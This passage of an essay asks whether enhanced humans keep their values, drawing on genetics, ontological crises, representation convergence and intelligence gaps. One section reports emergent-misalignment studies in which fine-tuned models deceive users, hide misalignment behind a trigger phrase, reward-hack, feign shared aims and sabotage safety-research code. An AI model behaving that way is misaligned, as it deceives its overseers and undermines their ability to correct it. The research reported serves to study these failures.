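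He has two main reasons for ranking brain emulation as the method most likely to distort values. Much of human motivation depends on structures below the cortex, which vary more in physiology than the cortex does and so would take more work to model accurately. Engineers would also fill in many missing details by trial and error until the emulation worked, whereas a child's mind takes shape in an ordinary human upbringing.

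The evidence from Parkinson's patients supports the first reason, since fairly crude changes to circuits below the cortex can produce strong new wants. Benson-Tilsen also observes that researchers know little about neural processes that last longer than about five seconds, and moods last for hours. The second reason depends on what the engineers test. An emulation of Ines with slightly too little affection could still pass every mathematics exam, so the engineers might correct errors in its reasoning long before anyone noticed the lack of affection.

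But his ranking of the risk doesn't account for the fact that engineers could keep an earlier copy of an emulation and compare its choices with those of the altered version. Nobody can do this with an adult who has had gene therapy. Emulation may be the method most likely to go wrong, but its errors may also be the easiest to correct, if the first copy was faithful and someone makes the comparison.

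Benson-Tilsen rates germline engineering as less risky because the child would still have a human body, a childhood, and the brain structures that support empathy. Researchers could raise the number of favourable variants gradually, see which ones go with traits such as sociopathy, and avoid those. The argument is good near the existing human range, and he wants to stay fairly near it. People 6 standard deviations above the mean already exist, so a target of 7 goes only a little further. He guesses that setting every known variant to its best value would turn out badly.

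The argument from observation is weaker in practice, because researchers would have to wait about twenty years to see what each group of children valued as adults. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country bans or heavily restricts gene editing in human embryos, and that no approved genetic therapy alters the germline.

Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, doubts that starting with a human helps much. He considers people whose IQs might reach 300 or more after repeated rounds of embryo selection. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, which defends the opposite view, quotes his conclusion that aligning such people looks easier than aligning AI only to those who assume that enhanced humans have some special access to human values. Benson-Tilsen can answer that this access comes from bodies,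 brains and childhoods that AI systems lack. That answer is fairly convincing for someone with an IQ of 205, but nobody knows whether the same brain structures would work the same way at 300.

### What comes with genes for intelligence

Genetic selection can also change traits that nobody selected for, because many variants affect more than one trait. Geneticists measure this overlap with a *genetic correlation*, which is 1 if the genetic effects on two traits go together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links to intelligence* (Savage, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) estimated that intelligence has a genetic correlation of about −0.2 with schizophrenia, between −0.3 and −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and about 0.25 with autism.

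These correlations are modest, and two of them are good news for parents who would like an intelligent child. Strong selection could still make them matter. If selection raises intelligence by $\Delta x$ standard deviations, the expected change in a correlated trait is

$$\Delta y = r_g\,\frac{h_y}{h_x}\,\Delta x,$$

where $r_g$ is the genetic correlation and $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. Suppose that the heritabilities are equal and that intelligence rises by 3.3 standard deviations, the gain in Benson-Tilsen's example. A correlation of 0.25 then raises the underlying tendency towards autism by about 0.8 standard deviations. If 2 in 100 children would otherwise have had a diagnosis, about 11 in 100 now would. At his full target of 7 standard deviations, the figure is about 38 in 100.

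These calculations extrapolate from measurements of ordinary people far beyond the range in which anyone has checked them. The correlation may also partly reflect how researchers recruited their subjects or who has children with whom. Autism often affects what people find interesting and what company they enjoy, though it doesn't mean caring less about others. A generation in which autism was much more common might therefore want a rather different society from the one its parents had in mind.

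Parents could avoid much of this by selecting on several traits at once, though the gain in intelligence would be smaller. That works only for traits with a reliable genetic score. Geneticists can predict IQ from DNA much better than they can predict agreeableness, and they have no good score for whether someone will keep a promise when it is no longer in their interest. The changes that matter most to shared values are therefore among the hardest to select against.

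### Narrow training and broad change in language models

Accidental changes are far easier to see in AI systems, because researchers can retrain the same model in several ways and compare the results. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The examples included nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model's responses sometimes included dangerous advice, deceptive statements to users, or claims that AI should enslave humans.

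On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They reported about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 in the version they published in *Nature* in 2026. The effect may grow with a model's ability, but these models differ in too many other ways to tell.

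When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the same flawed code produced no broad misalignment. This strongly suggests that the damage came from what the code implied about the assistant writing it, since only someone willing to harm a trusting user would write such code without being asked. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so an examiner who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

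Language models learn from text by all kinds of people, so they can imitate many sorts of character. Training that rewards one malicious act may strengthen a general malicious character, because that is an easy way for the network to fit the examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, directly supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

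The effect does not depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, was affected.

These experiments differ from Ines's treatment because the training examples were harmful and did not make the models more capable. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied something closer to an accident of enhancement in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat automatic tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks of the kind companies use to improve their models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it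 also began to cooperate with imaginary attackers and to pretend to share its trainers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in them, but the model stayed misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently. MacDiarmid and colleagues got better results by telling the model during training that cheating on these tests was acceptable. It still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because it no longer associated permitted cheating with having a dishonest character.

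If people are like this, Ines's values might depend less on how much intelligence she gains than on what she has to do to gain it. A year of treatment that rewarded her for outwitting her examiners could change her values more than a year that made mathematics easy. Nobody has run that experiment on people, and a human brain does not learn by imitating millions of authors, but Paul still has good reason to ask how her doctors measured her progress.

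## When a better picture of the world no longer contains what was valued

Even if the treatment left all of Ines's motives intact, she could still lose a goal by learning something. The villager may have lost his goal of pleasing the river spirit this way, when he learned hydrology and stopped believing the spirit existed.

An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology in which it can no longer tell what its goals mean. The term comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its goals refer to everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, in which coins are not basic objects, and the robot crashes because its utility function cannot process the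 new input.

A more intelligent agent should run into this problem more often, because it will understand the world better. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues that an agent's reason to improve its picture of the world can conflict with its reason to keep its goals, because the better picture may show that the old goals were "misguided, meaningless or even undefined". He imagines an AI system whose designers want it to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls.

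Even a strong drive to preserve its goal does not help this system. Gandhi could refuse the pill because the killings would be bad by his present values, but the system's present goal does not specify what "soul" should now refer to. The system could leave the goal unchanged and conclude that every possible future contains zero saved souls, but then it would have no reason to prefer one future to another. It could also refuse to learn, but it would have to know beforehand which discovery to avoid.

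Tegmark adds that people often drop their childhood goals as they grow up, and that there may be hints that more intelligent people change their goals more readily. He gives no data for the second claim, and growing up changes much more than intelligence. He also thinks that only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, would be sure to stay well defined, and he doubts that any of them would be worth having. Even these goals may not stay well defined. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it has to work out again what its goal means.

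### Translating a goal

An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it, and the agent might manipulate its inputs. If Ines wanted only to receive reports of people being able to see, forged reports would satisfy her.

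His alternative is to translate the goal. Call the agent's old ontology $O_0$ and its new one $O_1$. Each is a model with a finite number of states. At every step the agent acts, the world moves to a state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The utility function $U$ gives numbers only to the old states. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old ones. The utility of a new state $s'$ is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

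$$U_1(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U(s).$$

The difficult part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. Starting from a new state, the agent should be able to translate it into old terms, predict the effect of an action there, translate the prediction back with a second map $\psi$, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the opposite direction, and the models should agree about what the agent will observe. The agent chooses the two maps that minimize the total mismatch:

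$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

$T_i^x$ contains the effects of action $x$ in model $i$, and $A_i$ contains the probabilities of each observation. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse guide to the other. (The terms for observations follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula has an extra map in them.)

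De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares between look alike. A computer search found a map that matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end. De Blanc admits that someone could, at a stretch, prefer the square one step from the right end, since it is as far from the left end as the old goal was.

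He presents the method as a first attempt. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which an enhancement might well change. A more basic difficulty is that the sum does not include $U$. The agent chooses the map that predicts best without considering which distinctions it cares about, even though one that hardly affects its predictions could matter more to it than all the others.

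### Three old states and four new ones

Suppose Ines and Paul have always sorted patients into sighted, partially sighted and blind, and assigned these states utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ines helps to develop an implant that produces a condition they have no word for. Patients with the implant walk around chairs and catch balls, but insist that they see nothing. Something similar happens in blindsight, which can follow damage to the visual part of the brain. The new ontology has four states, and only three have obvious counterparts in the old one.

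One mapping goes by what the patients can do. They move around nearly as well as sighted people, so it treats the new condition as 80 per cent "sighted" and 20 per cent "partially sighted". Its utility is then

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5=0.9.$$

Another mapping goes by what the patients report and treats the condition as "blind".

| New state | Utility if ability decides | Utility if reports decide |
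|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 1 | 1 |
| Partially sighted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blind | 0 | 0 |
| Guided by the implant | 0.9 | 0 |

The difference matters when the foundation decides how to spend its money. Suppose it can afford either implants for 1,000 blind people or operations that fully restore sight for 300. Under the first mapping, the implants are worth 900 and the operations 300, but under the second the implants are worth nothing.

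De Blanc's criterion would tend to favour the first mapping if the agent's model consisted mostly of movement tests, and the second if it consisted mostly of interviews. With equal numbers of both, it might produce "partially sighted", which describes nobody who has the implant. More data would not settle the matter, because Ines and Paul could agree about everything the patients do and report and still have to decide whether they had wanted people to see or to be able to do what sighted people do. They never had to choose before, because every patient who could do one could do the other.

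### What the peers can check

Paul can follow the argument about the implant, but after radical enhancement Ines may have hundreds of new categories that he cannot learn, and she will have to decide how their shared goal applies to each. He would see only the results, such as a budget for soil research. She could not fully explain her translation of the goal in his terms, because it assigns utilities to states that his ontology lacks.

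Engineers could keep an unaltered copy of an emulated Ines and ask whether she approved of her successor's goals, but the copy would understand the question no better than Paul does. She could neither endorse nor reject a choice about states she could not conceive of, so nobody could say whether Ines's values had drifted.

Two agents that start with identical goals can also end up with different translations. De Blanc's program started its search from random values, and different runs ended at different maps, none of which a small change could improve. He ran it ten times and kept the best map. Two copies of Ines that each stopped after one search could translate the same goal differently without either making an obvious mistake. Their translations might also differ if one had met the implant patients at a football match and the other in a consulting room.

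Goal preservation could then make the disagreement permanent. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses people who valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One might keep valuing warmth under its new description, while another might conclude that real warmth had never existed and stop caring about it. Each would have a consistent set of values and no wish to change it. If Ines and Paul begin to disagree in this way, the best time to discuss it is before either has settled on an answer.

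### Physics students and lost faith

One reply is that people easily keep their values when their picture of the world changes. A student in her first quantum mechanics course learns that the world is not made of tiny solid objects with definite positions. This radically changes her picture of matter, but she still likes the same paintings and still plans to call her mother.

Dai's explanation makes this less reassuring. People usually keep their everyday ontology of themselves, other people and objects, and use the new physics only for particular predictions, without translating their goals into it. The student never has to decide which arrangement of particles counts as her mother, so she has avoided the problem without solving it.

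Ines could probably do the same to some extent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that any agent smaller than its world needs simplified models that include things like tables and chairs, however good its physics is. But it adds that models at different levels do not match perfectly and may contradict each other. Dai doubts that the human habit would work in a future where minds can be copied or merged. If ten copies of an emulated Ines were running, it would be unclear whether her goal "that I prosper" referred to one of them or to all ten, because her everyday ontology has only one "me".

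The usual counterexample is a believer who stops believing in God. The LessWrong wiki entry "Ontological Crisis" describes a person whose goals suddenly seem obsolete or even nonsensical, and who has to reconstruct their preferences. Dai disagrees, because someone who believed in God, themselves, other people and lifeless matter has lost only the first of these, and the rest are as familiar as before. He suspects that people who claim to value everything for God's sake mostly had other values all along and can fall back on them.

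In the comments on Richard Ngo's post *Which Values Are Stable Under Ontology Shifts?*, one participant compares the former believer to a boy who comes home expecting a cake that his mother was too busy to bake. He is disappointed, but he likes cake as much as ever. Another participant objects that the missing cake does not make anything else less good, whereas many believers think other things are good because God exists. The analogy fits someone who mainly looked forward to meeting God, but not a monk who has given up marriage and forty years of his life because he thought God wanted him to. The monk has to decide, without his old reasons, whether poverty and prayer are still worth anything.

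### What separates the cases

The size of a change in an agent's picture of the world is a poor guide to its effect on the agent's goals. Quantum mechanics changes the description of everything the student owns, but her paintings are still there. A believer who stops believing in God may describe ordinary objects much as before, yet find most of his plans affected. It seems to matter more how many other values depended on what was lost, and whether the new picture contains something that can replace it.

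Where there is a good replacement, Arbital suggests that by default, when an agent learns what something consists of, it should feel about the parts as it felt about the whole. A person who loves warmth should love it just as much after learning that it is moving particles. But someone who had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers would discover that the word covered two unrelated things, and the default would no longer give an obvious answer. The implant is a similar case because it separates abilities from experiences, which Ines and Paul had always counted together.

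Ngo expects many human values to fit badly into better ontologies, because they began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives. Someone who disapproves of betting might learn to see every decision under uncertainty as a bet, and would then find it hard to keep disapproving of betting. One critic answers that betting is still a good category, because buying groceries involves much less risk than a bet. The critic is probably right about groceries, but the old rule survives in the new ontology only after someone decides that it was about large risks.

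Vague goals may be easier to carry over into a new picture of the world. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) proposes that people survive these crises because their goals are imprecise. A villager who vaguely wanted to "do right by the river" has less to repair than one who wanted only the spirit's approval. If so, enhancement could make the crises harder to survive by making goals more exact, as Omohundro expected self-improvement to do. But vagueness also has a drawback for peers, because a vague goal can be translated in more ways.

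*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies some concepts that are safe to translate between two agents that make the same predictions about shared observations but explain them differently. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An agent can work it out from any large part of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, one part gives it no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove from these two facts that any model that fully explains how the parts are related must contain the temperature in some form.

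A goal about temperature should therefore survive a change of physics if the agent still cares about temperature, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent can find the concept again. Some sets of observations contain no concept that the theorem covers, and nobody has shown that it covers "honest" or "sees". The theorem also applies only to observations about which the agents make the same predictions, and a person who loses faith in an afterlife changes some of their predictions.

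*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, argues instead that the difficulty of translation puts some agents at a competitive disadvantage. A machine devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating "paperclip" into each new physics, and over time it would lose to rivals that simply wanted more intelligence or power. The post doesn't estimate how much extra work this translation would take, and it could be tiny for a machine that already has to recognize steel and wire. The argument also concerns which agents win a competition, so it says little about what Ines would come to want if she had no rivals. The post names evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that kept their literal training goals through major changes of ontology. To look for that evidence, researchers would need to identify a model's goals and work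 out what they referred to before and after the change.

AI systems based on language models may have to interpret their goals long before they discover new physics. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes a hypothetical system trained to think carefully about the goals its users give it. If it examines its own top-level goals with the same care, it finds that they are very uncertain. For instance, a system that had learned to "help people" might have to decide whether an emulated Ines was a person, and whether ten copies of her counted as ten people.

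## Whether agents of unequal ability can share a picture of the world

Paul could check more of what Ines has done with their shared goal if they still used roughly the same concepts. An optimist would argue that they would, because they live in the same world and any mind that learns enough about it should discover the same structure. A pessimist would answer that a mind with far more room for detail will use distinctions that smaller minds cannot hold. Nobody can test either view on radically enhanced people, but researchers can compare weaker and stronger neural networks with each other and with humans.

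### Whether better models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and learn from more data, even when one network learns only from pictures and another only from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of one world, and good enough learners will infer what that world is like.

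A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose two networks process the same thousand photographs, one of which shows a lighthouse. Each network has ten photographs whose representations are closest to that of the lighthouse. If three photographs are on both lists, the networks score 0.3 for the lighthouse. The overall score for $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours is the average

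$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave one of them pictures from Wikipedia and the other the captions.

Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to vision models. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

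They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. For one family of learners, which learn to distinguish things that occur together from things paired at random, they also have a proof. The similarity that such a learner assigns to two events $a$ and $b$ approaches

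$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. This depends only on the events, so a learner that sees pictures and one that reads sentences should end up with the same similarities. But the proof assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about the events, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. Where information is missing, Huh and colleagues expect the poorer representation to match the richer one only up to a limit, which also depends on the capacity of each network.

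That limit matters a great deal in Paul's case. Huh and colleagues summarize their result by adapting Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." If minds are like this, Ines should come to share a picture of the world with other radically enhanced agents. But Paul is like the weak model, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect that he will share it too.

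### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can look more similar for reasons unrelated to the world. Representations with more numbers in them resemble each other more by chance. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, these networks have more chances to produce a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

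After this correction, the correlation between the language model's ability and one standard measure of the inputs' overall arrangement fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly rough. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the original comparison between pictures and text used only 1,024 pairs. With so few, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the agreement score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model could now find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. The models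 still agreed about broad categories. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning, did not match vision models more closely than older ones did.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand, so the same score is harder to achieve in the larger one. They also find that the correction for the number of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of single models, without comparing any two. They therefore regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

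*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that relations between inputs converge across the whole collection as well as among close neighbours. The study joins all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible links and checks whether two models produce the same tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models connected an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the evidence from close neighbours.

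Agreement about broad categories holds up in all of these tests, and it would let Ines and Paul go on talking about patients, villages and money. They might still disagree about finer distinctions, such as the one at issue in the dispute over the implant. But the comparison of pictures with text may understate how much they would agree, because they have the same senses. In Koepke and colleagues' largest collections, pairs of models that processed the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. One of these pairs was two language models, one more than four times the size of the other. A radical enhancement would be a much bigger step, and it might add new senses.

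### Where better models match people less

A network can become more like other networks without becoming more like a person. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) used a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that most helped in recognizing an object. Players tended to choose an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. The researchers then worked out which parts of the same pictures most influenced 84 networks.

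The network that agreed most with people, DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent of the agreement that people had with one another. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to agree with people less. The most accurate, ConvNext, named 85.8 per cent of the objects correctly but reached only 22 per cent of the agreement between people, no better than a network with 63 per cent accuracy.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a similar reversal in networks used to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Predictions improved along with object recognition until the networks recognized objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, and then got worse. A 2023 network that recognized objects better than people was no better at predicting the neurons' activity than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues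 suspect that the newer networks rely on cues such as background textures, which primates use much less.

The newest results are mixed. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) finds that larger vision models are more useful for decoding what a person is seeing from brain activity, provided that researchers use the representation from a middle layer rather than the last one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that larger models that handle both pictures and text start out closer to people's judgements about which objects are similar. The measures may also be flawed. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different models get similar scores for resembling a brain, so the scores may not identify the models that really do.

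Reading provides a cleaner test. The *surprisal* of a word is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{word}\mid\text{the words before it}).$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. People slow down at surprising words, so a model that assigned words the same probabilities as readers do would predict where they slow down. Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times more accurately. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the size of the models and the amount of text they were trained on. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words). With more training, their predictions of reading times got worse even though they kept improving at predicting the text.

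Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than thirty years to read two billion tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that large models are too good at predicting rare words. A reader hesitates over an unusual surname that the model can predict because it has learned where that surname tends to appear. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports the general pattern. The best predictors of reading time behave like simple counts of short word sequences, which predict text poorly.

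Ines could have the same trouble when she explains her soil research. She might skip the step that Paul finds hardest because she no longer notices that it is a step. But the reading studies compare a model's own expectations with people's, and an agent can know that other people expect something different. Most adults, for example, can guess which words a six-year-old will stumble over. When Fel and colleagues added the human markings to their networks' training, the networks became more like people and slightly better at recognizing objects. The gap therefore depends at least partly on what a network learns from, and greater ability does not make it inevitable.

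### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If an enhanced agent acquires new concepts, it may be able to teach them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to improve a weaker version of the program and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

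Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero contains chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

This is good evidence that a person can learn something from a mind much better at a task, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap teaching can close. Four players are too few to estimate the benefit reliably, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. They were also among the best chess players in the world, whereas Paul is an ordinary administrator trying to follow a genius. And a grandmaster who finds the right move more often may have learned a useful habit without acquiring AlphaZero's concept.

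Schut and colleagues also kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the ones grandmasters saw were likely to be teachable. Their study can therefore show that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not what share of them. A concept might depend on forty features of a position at once, with the importance of each depending on all the others. A grandmaster could understand every feature separately and still be unable to use the concept during a game.

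People can sometimes test a choice without understanding the reasons for it. A chess player who doesn't see the point of a move can play it against a strong opponent and find out within a few hours whether it works. But Paul might have to wait twenty years to find out whether soil research prevents blindness, and by then the endowment would be gone.

### Humans aligned with ants

Paul also has to instruct Ines, because he wants some say in what Ines does. In AI safety, people hope to tell a superintelligent system (one far more intelligent than any human) what matters to them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that this would be difficult even if the system were entirely willing. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and writes short memoirs for these humans under different forms of control.

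In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and a disease kills the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. Conitzer points out that the ants could not have forbidden the farms in advance or understood them afterwards.

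Stricter rules prevent the farms but also prevent most of the help. If humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is but cannot explain an infection. If humans may only do things an ant would recognize, they can lead a sick ant away from its colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus. If the anthill is sacred and everything else can be changed, the humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to spread there in slightly different anthills.

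In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some disagreement, it decides to send a few ants travelling at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same kind of creature. Paul ran into the same problem when he thought of asking an unaltered copy of Ines about her successor's goals.

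The ant analogy probably exaggerates the problem for a moderately enhanced agent. People, unlike ants, can say "ask us before you do anything we would find strange". They also keep extending what they can understand, with help from books and each other. Conitzer considers this reply but doubts that people can come to understand everything important, citing quantum physics, which still defies intuition after a century. That example only partly supports his doubt, since engineers with no intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics can still specify very precisely what they want a laser to do. Conitzer also suggests that many alignment researchers may have less extreme systems in mind, such as an AI that far surpasses people in engineering but not in everything.

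He also sets aside the possibility that people enhance their own minds, which is Ines's case. She would be like a human who used to be an ant, still speaks the language, and remembers what the anthill was for. That should make her much better than Conitzer's council at interpreting Paul's present wishes. It would help less with choices that neither she nor Paul had imagined, because she would have no earlier opinion about them to remember.

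### Gaps in intelligence between people

Differences in intelligence among ordinary people are small by comparison, but psychologists have studied them directly. Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who worked with exceptionally gifted children, claimed in *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942) that a person can rarely lead others whose IQ is more than about 30 points lower, because they would not understand each other well enough. She based this claim on observing children and did not test it on adults at work.

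In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned the same idea into a mathematical model. A more intelligent member of a group can solve more of its problems, but fewer members can follow the solutions. In the version that researchers later tested, influence peaks at about 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points) above the group's average, so the ideal leader of a group with an average IQ of 100 would have an IQ of about 118.

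Antonakis, House and Simonton tested this in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, close to Simonton's prediction. Very few managers have an IQ above 145, so we can't infer from the curve what would happen at 205, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes for. But even his "strong" enhancement, of 30 to 50 points, would take an average person to Hollingworth's limit or beyond.

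These studies measure influence, not shared values. A manager with an IQ of 140 may want what her team wants and still explain it badly, and a manager of more ordinary intelligence may be popular while leading the team towards something it would hate. Simonton's model also depends on the gap between a leader and the group, so Ines might have no trouble leading people who had all received her treatment. She might also keep Paul's support, since a treatment that increased her charisma as well could make him more willing to follow her without helping him understand her any better.

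## Whether longer reflection leads to agreement

Ines's values could also change just because she thinks about them for longer, without an accident in her treatment or a discovery about the world. Suppose she asks herself whether it is as bad for a man of ninety to lose his sight as for a girl of nine, and whether people who will be born a century from now count as much as people who are going blind today. She and Paul have always wanted fewer people to go blind, but that wish doesn't answer either question. Her answers will affect how she wants to spend the endowment, and Paul may find them strange.

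It isn't obvious how reasoning can change a final goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Steve Petersen, 2016) describes a dilemma he traces to David Hume. If an agent changes a final goal for a reason, that reason must come from some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

Petersen answers that most goals are too vague to act on until someone fills in the details. Even a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. It can look for the version of the goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants. This coherence can guide the choice without being a further goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still treats the matter as open, listing it among three philosophical problems for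 anyone who hopes to teach values to a machine.

Goal preservation gives Paul little protection against this sort of change, because when Ines decides how much a ninety-year-old counts, she believes she is finding out what her goal was rather than giving it up.

### Extrapolated values

An agent's *extrapolated values* are the values it would hold if it knew more and had thought longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would choose box B if he knew this, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extrapolate the wishes of all of humanity in the same way, on much harder questions, and act where the extrapolated wishes agree.

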